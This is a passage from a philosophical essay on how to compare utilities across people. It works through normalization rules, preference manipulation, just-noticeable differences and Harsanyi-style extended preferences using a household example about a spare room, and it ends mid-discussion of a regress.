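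The exchange rate in this proof depends on a comparison between people, which enters through anonymity. Anonymity requires the household's ranking to stay the same when Ana and Ben exchange preferences. But if Ana is passionate about music and Ben is lukewarm about everything, exchanging their preferences does not exchange how strongly they feel, so someone who thinks passion matters has no reason to expect the same ranking. When people's preferences are the only input, anonymity rules out both favouritism and giving any weight to passion. Karni and Weymark make the comparison more openly by adding a condition to Harsanyi's axioms. It requires impartiality when two people have conflicting preferences "of equal strength" and everyone else is indifferent. To apply it, we have to know what makes Ana's preference as strong as Ben's. We could measure each preference against that person's own best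 and worst options, but this is the 0-to-1 rule again.

### Which options count

Scaling each person's utilities from worst to best also requires deciding whether to consider only the options on the menu or every option possible in the setting. Peitler and Schlag derive a rule of each kind. They notice that Arrow relied on two separate restrictions. The first forbids the group to use preferences about options that aren't on the menu. The second forbids it to change its ranking of two options when the menu changes. Relaxing the first gives a rule that scales each person's utilities over every possible option, and relaxing the second gives one that scales them over the menu.

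When utilities are scaled over the menu, options nobody will choose can decide the result. Suppose the landlord mentions a fifth possibility, letting the room to a lodger. Ana thinks a lodger would be exactly as bad as C. Ben dreads the idea, and is indifferent between A and an even chance of a lodger or a workshop, so the lodger has a utility of −1 for him. His utilities now span twice the range, so rescaling them halves the weight of his preferences among the other options.

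| Options on the menu | What Ana gains from A instead of B | What Ben loses | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 1 | 1 | tie |
| A, B, C and D | 0.9 | 1 | B |
| A, B, C, D and a lodger | 0.9 | 0.5 | A |

Each person's opinion of the piano and the workshop is the same in every row. A landlord who would rather buy a piano can get them to choose it by threatening them with a lodger.

When there are only two options, everyone who isn't indifferent has exactly one unit at stake, so the rule becomes a majority vote. If Ana, Ben and Chloe voted on two options at a time, they would end up in the same cycle again.

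A majority vote can also produce a terrible result. Peitler and Schlag use an example from Pearce in which five children face two options. Under x, four of them get 1,001 toys each and the fifth dies of an illness. Under y, the four get 1,000 toys each and the fifth recovers. If each child's utility is scaled using only these two options, x wins by 4 to 1. If the scale also covers outcomes in which one of the other children dies, losing a toy counts for almost nothing and y wins easily.

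That is a powerful reason to look beyond the menu, but somebody then has to decide which other possibilities to include. Scaling over the lives that Ana and Ben could realistically have in their town may favour the workshop, while scaling over all human lives may favour the piano. The previous section's two reference changes, escaping destitution and escaping solitary confinement, led to different rooms in the same way.

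Peitler and Schlag warn that a planner who may tailor the context to each decision can justify almost anything, so they recommend using only their two rules. They favour the menu as the context for bargaining, where a fair share depends on what the parties could achieve together, and the whole setting for public policy, where it keeps a series of yes-or-no decisions consistent. This limits the planner's freedom, but a household arguing over a spare room is both bargaining and making policy for itself, so the recommendation doesn't settle which context to use there.

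### Hausman's argument from preference satisfaction

Most defenders of the 0-to-1 rule think it is fair. Hausman (1995), in *The Impossibility of Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, argues for it on different grounds, as part of an attack on the theory that a person's welfare consists in getting what she prefers, whatever she feels about it.

If that theory is right, a utility number describes only how high an outcome stands in someone's ranking. A person's preferences are completely satisfied at the top of her ranking and not satisfied at all at the bottom. Two people at the top must then be equally well off, and so must two people at the bottom. Someone who suspects that Ana's bottom is lower than Ben's must be thinking of something other than preference satisfaction, such as how miserable Ana would feel. Lotteries determine the positions in between, which gives the 0-to-1 rule.

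Hausman supports this by imagining that a person's preferences change. Suppose Ben is at the top of his ranking, and his preferences change until they match Ana's, leaving him still at the top and exactly as well off as before. He must now be as well off as Ana would be at the top of her ranking, because he has the same preferences and they are equally well satisfied. Since the change didn't affect his welfare, he must have been that well off before it too.

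The ranking has to include everything a person has ever conceived of, not just the options for a spare room, and it has to have a top and a bottom. If Ana could always imagine something better, every outcome would be infinitely far from the top, and no comparison would be possible. If her preferences had an order but no measurable strength, Hausman thinks we could distinguish only three positions: the top, the bottom and somewhere in between.

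These comparisons have little to do with what we care about when we ask who is better off. Someone who is good at imagining bliss has a higher top to her scale, so she counts as worse off than a less imaginative neighbour with the same ordinary life, while someone who is good at imagining horrors counts as better off. Hausman accepts these results and blames the theory that welfare is preference satisfaction. He argues that morality requires sensible comparisons of how well off people are, and that preference satisfaction can't supply them, so welfare must be something else.

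Sevilla (2009), in *Interpersonal comparisons of well-being, the evaluative attitudes, and type correspondence*, reaches a similar verdict. Suppose we could read minds and saw that John is depressed although he has his best option, while someone else is happy with hers. The 0-to-1 rule counts them as equally well off. A defender of the rule might object that nobody could be depressed with his best option, but that objection assumes a connection between choices and feelings, and the rule relies on choices in order to avoid claims about feelings.

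One can dispute the first step of Hausman's argument. Two people might both have everything they want, yet one might be better off because she wanted it more, just as two full glasses can hold different amounts of water. Hausman can reply that a ranking doesn't include how much anyone wants anything, so his opponent needs an account on which more than the ranking matters. Barrett (2019), in *Interpersonal comparisons with preferences and desires*, argues that the solution is to separate preferences from desires. Ana's preference for A over B only compares the two, but her desire for a piano could have a strength of its own, and it could be stronger than Ben's desire for a workshop. This saves a theory close to the one Hausman attacks, although Ana and Ben would still have to find out how strong their desires are.

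Weintraub, in *The Impossibility of Interpersonal Utility Comparisons: A Critical Note* (1996), also rejects Hausman's case for the 0-to-1 rule, and argues that Hausman's demand for acceptable comparisons would undermine other plausible theories of the good. For example, if welfare is pleasure, we face Jevons's doubt about comparing the feelings in two minds. Hausman's argument still works against anyone who thinks choices reveal everything about welfare. But it gives Ana and Ben no reason to use the rule, since he thinks its comparisons are the wrong ones to care about.

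### Equal variance

The 0-to-1 rule looks only at the two ends of a person's scale. MacAskill, Cotton-Barratt and Ord, in *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons*, propose equalising how widely all of a person's utilities spread out. They measure the spread by the variance, the average squared distance from the mean, or equivalently by its square root, the standard deviation:

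u*(x) = [u(x) − mean] / standard deviation.

Subtracting the mean has no effect on the choice, so we can leave it out. If the four options are equally likely, Ana's utilities have a mean of 0.4 and lie 0.6, 0.1, 0.3 and 0.4 away from it. Her variance is 0.155 and her standard deviation about 0.394. Ben's utilities have a mean of 0.5 and all lie 0.5 away from it, so his standard deviation is 0.5. The totals are

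A: 1/0.394 + 0 ≈ 2.54, and B: 0.1/0.394 + 1/0.5 ≈ 2.25.

The exchange rate is 0.5/0.394, or about 1.27. That is above the threshold of 10/9, so they get the piano. Ben puts every option at one of two extremes, so his utilities have a large spread, and the rule shrinks his scale to compensate.

MacAskill and his co-authors mainly apply their rule to moral theories. A person who is unsure which theory is true may want to weigh the stakes under each, but theories, like people, have no common unit. In their example, Sophie has 99% confidence in a utilitarian theory on which outcomes range from ten billion lives of agony to ten billion happy lives, and 1% in a theory that absolutely forbids lying. A murderer comes to her door, and she could save her family by lying. If both theories are put on a scale from 0 to 1, the lie is as bad on the absolutist theory as ten billion lives of agony are on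 the utilitarian one, so she must not lie. The absolutist theory has this much influence because it sorts nearly every option into "permitted" or "forbidden" and puts the two at opposite ends of the scale. This sorting produces a large spread, so the theory has much less influence under the variance rule.

Their general principle is that every theory, or every person, should have equal say, and they turn it into geometry. Ana's four utilities are the coordinates of a point in a space with four dimensions. Someone who was indifferent between all the options would have four equal coordinates and no influence on the choice. The further Ana is from the nearest point of that kind, the more say she has. Her distance is

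√(0.6² + 0.1² + 0.3² + 0.4²) ≈ 0.79,

and Ben's is 1. Making these distances equal gives an exchange rate of 1.27 again, since the distance is always proportional to the standard deviation.

A second argument is based on voting power. Suppose we know nothing about what the other members of a group want, and we give one member a tiny amount of extra weight. On average, this improves the group's choice by some amount, as that member judges it. The three philosophers prove that this amount is the same for everyone only if all members' utilities have equal variance, provided that we measure it on the same scales the group uses to choose. If we instead count only how often the extra weight would change the result, we get a different rule, which equalises the average gap in utility between two options.

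Variance also depends on how we count options. Suppose the landlord offers the piano in black, brown or white, and neither Ana nor Ben cares about the colour. If we count these as three equally likely options, Ana's standard deviation rises to 0.428 and Ben's falls to 0.471. The exchange rate drops to about 1.10, just below the threshold, and the workshop wins by 2.35 to 2.34, so Ana loses the piano because it comes in more colours. The 0-to-1 rule avoids this problem because copies of an option never change the best or the worst.

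One remedy is to give the three pianos together the probability that one had before. MacAskill and his co-authors do something like this by measuring variance over all the options a person might ever face, weighting each by its probability before any evidence came in. They also prefer this broad version because it lets one decision matter more to a person than another, and because they show that any rule that rescales for every decision can lead to cycles. But the rule needs a single set of probabilities, and Ana and Ben may disagree about them. MacAskill and his co-authors reply that every method of combining people's preferences under uncertainty has this difficulty. They are right, but under their rule even a choice among options that are certain depends on which probabilities the rule uses.

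Gustafsson argues in *Second Thoughts About My Favourite Theory* that variance scaling can also recommend a series of choices that is worse, according to every theory involved, than the opposite series. This kind of problem can arise when a rule rescales each decision separately. Suppose Ana and Ben first choose between A and B, and then between an oven, which Ana slightly prefers, and a freezer, which Ben wants five times as much as the workshop. The rule treats both decisions as ties, so it allows them to give Ben the workshop and Ana the oven, even though both would prefer the opposite choices.

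### Idle wishes and false reports

Ana daydreams about becoming a famous concert pianist. She would swap the piano for a 1% chance of that career and a 99% chance of a bare workshop, so the career has a utility of 100 for her. If her scale has to include it, the 0-to-1 rule divides her other utilities by 100. B then beats A by 1.001 to 0.01, and Ben gets the room because of Ana's daydream.

The variance rule can do better because it accounts for how unlikely the career is. If the career has a one-in-a-million chance and the other options split the remaining probability equally, the exchange rate falls only from 1.27 to 1.23 and she keeps the piano, but at one chance in ten thousand, the rate falls to 0.47 and she loses it. People can rarely estimate the probability of a daydream accurately enough to tell these cases apart.

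Both rules also reward people for misdescribing their preferences. Under the 0-to-1 rule, Ana can claim that the small keyboard in the workshop means nothing to her. B then scores 1 instead of 1.1, and A, B and C all tie. If a random draw breaks the tie, her expected utility is about 0.37, compared with 0.1 if she is honest.

Under the variance rule, Ben gains by a subtler lie, which is to claim moderate views on every option except the two in contention. He says that C and D are both exactly halfway between A and B for him. Because his claimed preferences have fewer extremes, the rule stretches his scale, and the gap between A and B grows from 2 standard deviations to 2.83. B now beats A by 3.08 to 2.54.

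Choosing a different scale would not fix this. *Intertheoretic utility comparison*, a blog post by a collaborator of the three philosophers, states that any rescaling rule that respects the Pareto condition and avoids a dictator can be manipulated by lying and is sensitive to irrelevant alternatives. Ana and Ben might accept the risk of lying, since they know each other well and would probably notice it. But the sensitivity to irrelevant alternatives affects them even if they are both honest.

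### The smallest noticeable difference

Another proposal is to measure each person's utility in the smallest differences that person can perceive. In 1881 Edgeworth wrote that the smallest perceptible increments of pleasure are "equateable" between persons. Leo Goodman and Harry Markowitz revived the idea in 1952 by counting the levels of preference that each person can tell apart.

Argenziano and Gilboa (2018), in *Perception-Theoretic Foundations of Weighted Utilitarianism*, give it a modern form, which is how they hope to extract comparisons from consumers' choices. They start from an example by the psychologist R. Duncan Luce. A person can't taste the difference between a cup of coffee with one grain of sugar and a cup with two, or between two grains and three. If indifference were transitive, she would have to be indifferent to any amount of sugar, which few people are. Luce therefore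 supposed that a person prefers x to y only when

u(x) − u(y) > δ,

where δ is the smallest difference she notices. Psychologists usually set it at the difference that people detect 75% of the time. Between any two outcomes there is then a roughly definite number of noticeable steps, which we could in principle count from choices without using lotteries.

Suppose for simplicity that these steps are evenly spaced on the scales we already have, and that Ana can notice differences as small as 0.05 and Ben differences as small as 0.04. Going from B to A moves Ana up 0.9/0.05 = 18 steps and Ben down 1/0.04 = 25 steps. One of her utils is worth 0.8 of his, and the workshop wins because Ben would lose more steps than Ana would gain.

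To justify counting one person's step the same as another's, Argenziano and Gilboa assume that society also has a smallest difference it cares about. When a change affects only one person, society must prefer it exactly when she does and be indifferent if she can't notice it. Moving Ana up by one step is the largest improvement she fails to notice, so it must also be the largest that society ignores, and the same is true for Ben. Each step therefore adds the same amount to society's utility whoever takes it, so over whole steps society's utility is a sum in which each person's weight is 1/δ.

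This derivation is elegant because the sum follows from a condition about one person at a time. Yew-Kwang Ng's earlier derivation, from 1975, assumes that society sides with people who notice a change when nobody notices an opposite one. Argenziano and Gilboa object that society would then approve of taking a cent from someone who can't feel the loss to help someone who can feel the gain, which seems like deception. But they acknowledge that their own condition also compares people, because it makes society exactly as sensitive to Ana's affairs as she is, and to Ben's as he is.

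The rule gives attractive answers when people in greater need are also more sensitive to differences. A disabled driver notices every extra hundred metres from the car park and a fit one may not, so the disabled driver gets the nearer space. A starving person notices what ten cents will buy, while someone who consumes $500 worth of goods a day wouldn't notice another dollar's worth.

It does less well when noticing finer differences reflects refined taste rather than stronger feeling. In *Games and Decisions* (1957), Luce himself and Howard Raiffa questioned whether Goodman and Markowitz should have counted everyone's levels equally. Ben may divide his experiences into only a few grades and care enormously about each step, while Ana distinguishes dozens of shades of piano tone and is mildly interested in each. If she trains her ear to notice differences of 0.03, the move to A becomes 30 steps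 for her and she wins the room, although she may enjoy the piano no more than before. The ratio between two people's thresholds could also change if psychologists used a detection rate of 90% instead of 75%.

Argenziano and Gilboa discuss a case of this kind, in which a connoisseur and a novice share a fine bottle of wine and an ordinary one. Counting steps gives the fine wine to the connoisseur, who may have acquired the taste by being rich. They reply that over a longer period it can be worth giving the novice good wine, because the novice will learn to notice more and add more steps later. But a novice whose palate will never improve would still always get the ordinary wine.

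In *Welfare Economics and Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, Ng stays closer to Edgeworth and counts perceivable increments of happiness. This avoids the worry about trained ears, since Ana could learn to hear more without feeling more. But it still assumes that the smallest rise in happiness she can feel is as large as the smallest Ben can feel, which is one of the comparisons Jevons thought nobody could make.

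### Equal respect

Amartya Sen objected in 1970 that the 0-to-1 rule has no special claim to fairness, because other rules are equally symmetrical. One alternative sets each person's worst option at 0 and makes the utilities of all their options add up to 1. If everyone has the same number of options, this equalises the gap between each person's mean and worst utilities. Andrew Sepielli, writing about moral theories, asked why one shouldn't equalise the gap between the best and the mean instead. The table applies these and other measures to Ana and Ben, with the four options equally likely.

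| What the rule makes equal | Ana | Ben | Exchange rate r | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best minus worst | 1 | 1 | 1.00 | B |
| Best minus mean | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.83 | B |
| Mean minus worst | 0.4 | 0.5 | 1.25 | A |
| Standard deviation | 0.394 | 0.5 | 1.27 | A |
| Average gap between two options | 0.567 | 0.667 | 1.18 | A |
| Average distance from the median | 0.35 | 0.5 | 1.43 | A |

If Ana's preferences were reversed, the gaps between her options would stay the same size, but her mean minus worst would rise from 0.4 to 0.6, and the rule based on it would give her less weight. MacAskill and his co-authors reasonably reject both rules that use the mean in this way. The remaining four rules still give different answers about the room.

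The geometric argument doesn't settle which rule to use, because there is more than one way to measure distance. Straight-line distance leads to equal variances. Adding up the differences along each dimension leads to the rule based on the median, and taking only the largest difference leads to the 0-to-1 rule. The three philosophers favour straight-line distance because it treats all directions in the space alike, but they concede that mathematical taste might lead someone to prefer another measure. They tentatively conclude in favour of equal variances because both of their arguments lead to that rule. This agreement is some evidence for the rule if one already accepts that the aim is to give everyone equal say.

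Voting offers a good defence of this aim. Giving every adult one vote reflects the view that they are equals, and that nobody should have more power because they feel more strongly or are better at seeming to. It doesn't imply that they all care equally about the result. Someone who thinks there is no fact about the exchange rate between people's utilities can use equal scales for the same reason. So can someone who thinks there is a fact but doesn't want a person with enormous desires to get everything. Ana may be passionate and Ben lukewarm, but on this view that is no objection, because the rule is meant to treat them as equals rather than to measure how strongly they feel.

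Equal respect rules out giving Ana a weight of 2 because she moved in first. But all the rules in the table apply one formula to both people, so equal respect in this sense gives no reason to prefer one rule over another. A stronger notion of respect might favor one rule, but it could also rule them all out. The four healthy children in Pearce's example have no complaint if the sick child's life outweighs their toys, and giving each child an equal say over that choice would not respect the one who dies. If respect requires considering what people stand to lose, we can't tell whether a scale is respectful until we know how much each person stands to lose.

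Ana will naturally think that equal say means equal variance, and Ben that it means equal range. They could agree to choose a rule before the landlord makes any offer, so that neither could favour a rule because it would win them the room. Each would then have to consider how the rules would treat someone with Ana's preferences and someone with Ben's, and how bad it would be to lose as either of them.

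## Asking an observer to compare lives, and why the problem returns

To judge how bad losing the room would be for Ana and for Ben, an observer has to imagine being each of them. Harsanyi based a method of comparison on this exercise. In 1953, two years before his theorem about weighted sums, he proposed that people judge a society impartially when they choose as if they had an equal chance of being any of its members. He developed the method in a 1977 book.

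The observer imagines living in Ana's house with Ana's health, friends, upbringing and tastes, and then does the same for Ben. *Extended Preferences and Interpersonal Comparisons* (Adler, 2014) quotes Harsanyi calling this "imaginative empathy". It gives the observer extended preferences, which are preferences between being one person, with that person's situation and tastes, and being another person with theirs.

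### How an observer's lotteries give an exchange rate

An observer's choices among lotteries can reveal the exchange rate because, unlike Ana's, her lotteries can offer a chance of being either Ana or Ben. Suppose Chloe, who used to live with them, considers the lives that Ana and Ben would have with A (the piano) or C (only a workshop). She would most like to be Ana with the piano and least like to be Ben without his workshop, so we can give these lives utilities of 1 and 0. Being Ana with only a workshop in the house is as good to her as a lottery with a 60% chance of being Ana with the piano and a 40% chance of being Ben without his workshop, so that life has a utility of 0.6. Being Ben with his workshop is as good to her as a similar lottery with a 20% chance of being Ana with the piano, so its utility is 0.2.

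The piano then adds 0.4 to Ana's life and the workshop adds 0.2 to Ben's. Each gain is one util on the original scales, so Chloe values one of Ana's utils at 0.4/0.2 = 2 of Ben's. That is above the threshold of 10/9, so she favours the piano. Chloe also compares levels, since she would rather be Ana with only a workshop than Ben with his workshop.

Giving Chloe an equal chance of being either person leads to the same choice. Harsanyi required observers to accept how each person ranks their own possible lives, which he called the principle of acceptance. Ana puts B, the workshop with the keyboard, a tenth of the way from C to A, so being Ana with B must have a utility of 0.64 for Chloe. Chloe's expected utility is (1 + 0)/2 = 0.5 for option A and (0.64 + 0.2)/2 = 0.42 for B.

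Gandjour (*Perspectives on interpersonal utility comparisons*, 2024) objects that Harsanyi's conversion ratios only put everyone on a uniform scale and leave out how strongly people want things. That would be true if the observer counted the gap between best and worst options as the same for everyone. But Chloe thinks twice as much is at stake for Ana as for Ben. A more serious worry is that another observer might think twice as much is at stake for Ben.

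### Whether anyone can prefer to be someone else

Adler doubts that extended preferences of Harsanyi's kind make sense. He imagines Sue Dean, born in 1980, having to compare Cleopatra's life with Shakespeare's. If nobody could have been born many centuries earlier and still been the same person, Sue would have to choose between two impossible states of affairs.

Greaves and Lederman answer with an example from the philosopher John Perry, who noticed in a supermarket that someone was spilling sugar but did not realise that it was him. He straightened the sack in his trolley only when he thought "I am making a mess", and the thought "John Perry is making a mess" would not have been enough if he had forgotten his name. Preferences can have this first-person form too. Sue only has to make sense of a preference for being Cleopatra, not of a world in which Sue Dean is Cleopatra. She can have this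 preference while being sure who she is, because people often prefer things they know to be false, as when a sick person would prefer to be well.

Adler had considered this type of reply and objected that someone who knows who she is can treat such a scenario only as fiction. Sue might like a story about an addict who dies just as she resolves to recover more than one about a contented accountant, but she would rather live as the accountant. This shows only that observers can answer the wrong question. Chloe can still ask which life she would want to have, and ignore which would make a better story.

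Adler's other objection is harder to avoid. An observer who cares about justice might rather be a wrongdoer who goes to prison than one who escapes, even though the prisoner is worse off. Extended preferences can reveal well-being only if observers set such concerns aside.

### Why Harsanyi expected observers to agree

If every observer shared Chloe's extended preferences, Ana and Ben could adopt her exchange rate. Harsanyi thought that fully informed observers would agree. Suppose one observer prefers an adventurous life with a taste for adventure, while another prefers a quiet life with a taste for quiet. Harsanyi explained differences in taste by psychological laws that apply to both observers, and he concluded that they would agree if the descriptions of the lives included the causes of the tastes. The economist Serge-Christophe Kolm argued similarly that whatever makes two people's preferences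 differ can be included in what the preferences are about, and that their preferences will then be identical.

Broome (1993), in *A cause of preference is not an object of preference*, replies that this confuses what causes a preference with what the preference is for. In one of his examples, a person's preferences between comfort, c, and excitement, e, depend on his age, t:

U = (t/100) log c + (1 − t/100) log e.

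With 60 units of comfort and 40 of excitement, U is about 3.85 at the age of 40 and 3.93 at the age of 60. He may seem to prefer being older. But we can multiply the formula by 100/t to get

V = log c + (100/t − 1) log e,

which ranks every combination of comfort and excitement in the same way at every age. V falls from about 9.63 at 40 to 6.55 at 60. Neither formula describes a preference about age, because age only determines which ranking of comfort and excitement he has.

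We could likewise use psychological laws to work out how each observer ranks lives. Suppose Chloe grew up among musicians and the landlord among carpenters. We can add Ana's musical childhood to the description of her life, but the landlord will still judge that life as someone who grew up among carpenters. Broome prefers being an academic with an academic's values to being a financial adviser with a financial adviser's values, because he values knowledge. He knows he would value it less as an adviser, and he expects an adviser to have the opposite preference. This defeats the causal argument, because observers can disagree even if psychological laws determine all their preferences.

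Broome finds a better argument mixed in with it. If Chloe took on all of Ana's characteristics, nothing of Chloe's own personality would remain. That life would therefore be exactly as good for Chloe as it is for Ana, and the same is true for any other observer. So if people always prefer what would be better for them, observers must agree.

Broome accepts everything except the assumption that people prefer what would be better for them. Chloe's preference can't make Ana better off than Ben, so at most it could match some independent fact about who is better off, and only if it is rational and well informed. He doubts that such a fact exists for every pair of lives. The academic cares more about knowledge and the adviser more about luxury, and neither has to be irrational or mistaken. In a later paper, *Extended preferences* (1998), Broome takes the failure of these arguments to refute the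 view that preferences are our only source of information about well-being. He thinks we can compare people's well-being on some other basis.

### What happens when observers disagree

Suppose the landlord also acts as an observer. Like Chloe, he would most like to be Ana with the piano and least like to be Ben without a workshop, but he assigns different utilities than she does to the lives in between.

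| | Chloe | Landlord |
|---|---|---|
| Being Ana with the piano | 1 | 1 |
| Being Ana with only a workshop in the house | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| Being Ben with his workshop | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| Being Ben without his workshop | 0 | 0 |
| What the piano adds to Ana's life | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| What the workshop adds to Ben's life | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| Value of one of Ana's utils in Ben's utils | 2 | 0.5 |
| Choice between A and B | A | B |

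Ana and Ben might try averaging the two opinions. Chloe thinks one of Ana's utils is worth 2 of Ben's, and the landlord thinks it is worth 0.5. The average is 1.25, which is above 10/9, so they should get the piano. But they could just as well ask how many of Ana's utils one of Ben's is worth. Chloe's answer is then 0.5 and the landlord's is 2, so the average is again 1.25. That makes one of Ana's utils worth 1/1.25 = 0.8 of Ben's, which is below 10/9, so they should get the workshop with the keyboard.

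The result changes because the two averages give Chloe and the landlord different weights. One of Ben's utils has a size of 0.2 on Chloe's scale and 0.4 on the landlord's. To average in Ben's utils, we have to make these sizes equal, which means stretching Chloe's scale to twice its length relative to the landlord's. She then has two thirds of the weight. Averaging in Ana's utils stretches the landlord's scale instead and gives him two thirds. In general, if Chloe's weight on the scales in the table is w and the landlord's is 1 − w, the exchange rate is

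r = [0.4w + 0.2(1 − w)] / [0.2w + 0.4(1 − w)] = (1 + w)/(2 − w),

and the piano wins if w is above 11/19, or about 58%.

Greaves and Lederman (2016), in *Aggregating extended preferences*, point out that Harsanyi's aggregation theorem also applies to observers, so a combined ranking that meets its conditions must follow a weighted sum of the observers' utilities. Ana and Ben asked Chloe and the landlord how to weigh Ana's utility against Ben's, and now they have to decide how to weigh Chloe's utility against the landlord's.

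The geometric mean, the square root of 2 × 0.5, avoids the reversal. It equals 1 whichever unit they use, and it favours the workshop with the keyboard by 1.1 to 1. With an odd number of observers, the median also avoids the reversal, but it can disagree with the geometric mean. Suppose a third observer, a neighbour, thinks one of Ana's utils is worth 1.2 of Ben's. The median of the three rates is 1.2, which favours the piano, and the geometric mean is about 1.06, which favours the workshop. Anyone who recommends the geometric mean therefore has to explain why it is the right way to combine opinions.

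### Relying only on what observers agree about

Adler proposes a "Pooling Rule", which counts one life as at least as good as another only if every observer ranks it at least as high. The rule needs no common unit for the observers. Chloe and the landlord would both rather be Ana with only a workshop than Ben with his, so the rule implies that Ana is better off than Ben.

The same approach gives a range of exchange rates, from 0.5 to 2. The threshold of 10/9 is within that range, so Ana and Ben still can't choose between A and B. But they can rule out D, the music room with only the keyboard, even though Ana prefers it to B. D has a larger total than B only if one of Ana's utils is worth more than 2.5 of Ben's, and neither observer thinks it is.

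With many observers, however, requiring unanimity may settle almost nothing. Greaves and Lederman note that if even one informed and rational person thinks education makes a life worse, the rule can't rank an educated life above an otherwise identical life without education. In a country of any size, somebody will probably disagree about nearly every pair of lives. Greaves and Lederman think Queen Victoria was obviously better off than an average Roman slave, and that a theory of well-being fails if it makes nearly all such comparisons impossible. Adler replies that if facts about well-being consist in what idealised observers agree on, then there is no fact where they disagree. This is consistent, but it would give Ana and Ben less guidance each time they consulted someone new.

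### A theorem about combining observers

Greaves and Lederman also prove that it is hard to do better than unanimity. They call a rule for combining observers' rankings "spineless" if it never counts one life as better than another when even one observer has the opposite preference. Any rule that meets certain conditions, weaker than Arrow's, is spineless.

The rule must satisfy the Pareto condition and independence, both now applied to observers' rankings of lives, and "better than" must be transitive. The rule doesn't have to rank every pair of lives, since some pairs may be incomparable. It must work for every combination of rankings that observers might have of any four lives in some large set. It must also treat observers alike. It may give Ana's opinion extra weight when comparing her own possible lives, as long as it gives Ben's opinion the same extra weight when comparing his.

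The proof follows that of Arrow's theorem, in which the power to decide passed to smaller and smaller groups until one person had it. That step relied on completeness. Without it, two lives may be incomparable, so the process can stop before it reaches one person. The remaining group decides the ranking whenever its members agree, and each member can veto any ranking. Only one group can have this power. A rule that treats observers alike can't include Ana in the group and leave out Ben, so the group must contain everybody.

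Using observers' utilities instead of their rankings makes no difference as long as the independence condition is kept, for the reason Sen gave about ordinary utilities. One way to avoid the problem is to require the rule to work only for the preferences that observers actually have. Greaves and Lederman reply that people could have had other preferences, and a theory of well-being must also explain who would have been better off if they had. Another way is to allow "better than" to be non-transitive as long as it never forms a cycle. Greaves and Lederman concede that this might work but find it too strange to accept.

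They recommend dropping independence. Adler defends the condition by asking what relevant information about observers' preferences it leaves out. One answer is how strong those preferences are. That seems a good reason to drop independence, but a rule without it still has to use the extra information sensibly.

The Borda count does not satisfy independence, but Greaves and Lederman object that anyone who trusts positions in a ranking could use the positions in Ana's and Ben's own rankings, without observers. They prefer to start from the Kemeny–Young rule, which picks the ranking that has the fewest pairwise disagreements with the observers' rankings. Suppose nine observers rank three lives. Four rank them X, Y, Z from best to worst, three rank them Y, Z, X, and two rank them Z, X, Y. Majorities prefer X to Y, Y to Z, and Z to X, the last by five to four. The rule chooses X, Y, Z, which has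 10 pairwise disagreements with the observers' rankings, while the next best ranking has 12. X therefore ranks above Z although most observers prefer Z, and it would rank below Z if nobody had considered Y.

This rule gives no observer a veto, but it only ranks lives and gives no exchange rate. Greaves and Lederman therefore suggest looking for a version that uses observers' utilities. Such a version would have to measure how far Chloe's utilities are from the landlord's, which depends on the unit of each scale. Fixing those units would require choosing among rules like equal range and equal variance, which gave different answers about the room when Ana and Ben applied them to themselves.

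Theories of morality can face this problem too. Some philosophers hold that moral facts depend on what a group of ideal advisers would prefer. In *Aggregating Moral Preferences*, Adler (2016) asks what the moral facts would be if the advisers still disagreed.

### Greaves and Lederman's trilemma

In a companion paper, Greaves and Lederman ask whether extended preferences, given a good rule for combining observers, could rescue the theory that a person's well-being consists in getting what he or she prefers. On that theory, Ana is better off with a piano if she prefers having one. It also seems that if everybody would rather have one life than another, the first life must be better. Greaves and Lederman show that these two ideas can conflict.

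Suppose there were two spare rooms, so that one person could have a piano and the other a workshop. Ana would prefer the piano for herself, and Ben would prefer the workshop. Suppose also that both would rather be Ana with a workshop than Ben with a workshop, and both would rather be Ben with a piano than Ana with a piano. Ana with a piano is better off than Ana with a workshop, by her own preference. Ana with a workshop is better off than Ben with a workshop, because both would rather be Ana in that case. Ben with a workshop is better off than Ben with a piano, by his own preference. Ben with a piano is better off than Ana with a piano, because both would rather be Ben in that case. The comparisons form a circle, although each person's extended preferences are consistent.

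Harsanyi's principle of acceptance would prevent this. Ana can hold these preferences consistently only if she thinks being Ben with a piano is better than being Ben with a workshop, and under the principle she cannot disagree with Ben about his own life. But Greaves and Lederman see no reason why rational people must follow it. In an example they take from Broome, Olga values intellectual achievement and Neil values high earnings. Olga might have so little regard for a banker's values that, even if she had to have them, she would still want to be an academic. If such preferences are rational, comparisons based on extended preferences can conflict with the theory they were meant to rescue.

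A defender could answer that fully informed people know which lives are better, and that rational people never rank a worse life above a better one. The principle of acceptance then follows, because Ben's preference makes the workshop better for him and Ana would know that. But if informed people can still disagree about how to rank different people's lives, then whenever they disagree about two such lives, neither can be better than the other. This brings back the near-total incomparability that resulted from requiring unanimity.

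The remaining option is to require rational preferences to match the facts about well-being exactly. Everyone then agrees, but the explanation is circular, because whether Olga's preferences are rational depends on which life is better, and which life is better depends on what rational people prefer. Greaves and Lederman compare this to explaining why 1 + 1 = 2 by saying that a rational person believes it, and then defining a rational person as someone who believes the truths of mathematics. They conclude that extended preferences can't be the basis for comparisons, and suggest looking instead at the structure of each person's own preferences or at how strong people's desires are.

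### Adler's sympathetic observers

Adler drops the requirement that observers imagine being someone else. An observer compares two of Ana's possible lives by asking herself which she would choose for Ana if she cared only about Ana. Sue Dean can want the best for Cleopatra without having to be her. An observer who cares only about a wrongdoer won't want him to go to prison for the sake of justice.

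This method can't compare Ana with Ben, because nobody can care only about her and only about him at the same time. Adler instead asks observers to judge directly who is better off and, for unit comparisons, suggests asking them whose gain is larger. He also considers using the lotteries an observer would choose on Ana's behalf, but these choices again compare only Ana's possible lives, so the observer still has to connect her lives with Ben's.

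Adler explains who is better off by what observers believe about who is better off, which may seem circular. He replies that we can explain redness in a similar way, since a red object is one that looks red to normal observers. Critics could also call his view paternalistic, because a caring observer might prefer a healthier life for someone who would rather have more fun. Adler thinks care can sometimes justify that preference, but readers who disagree can require that each person's self-interested preferences determine which of their own possible lives is better.

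The comparison with colour shows that his account isn't empty, but it is most convincing where observers agree, as they usually do about red. Greaves and Lederman object that he has given up explaining comparisons by preferences, since a belief about who is better off is not a preference. The objection is serious for anyone who thinks well-being is just a matter of preferences. It matters less to Ana and Ben, who can reasonably ask people who know them for an opinion even if preferences don't explain what makes the opinion true.

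### When the regress is vicious

If Chloe and the landlord disagree, Ana and Ben could ask other people how to weigh the two opinions. Those people may also disagree, and someone would then have to weigh their opinions. Philosophers call such a series a regress, and they call it vicious if it prevents the original question from ever being answered.

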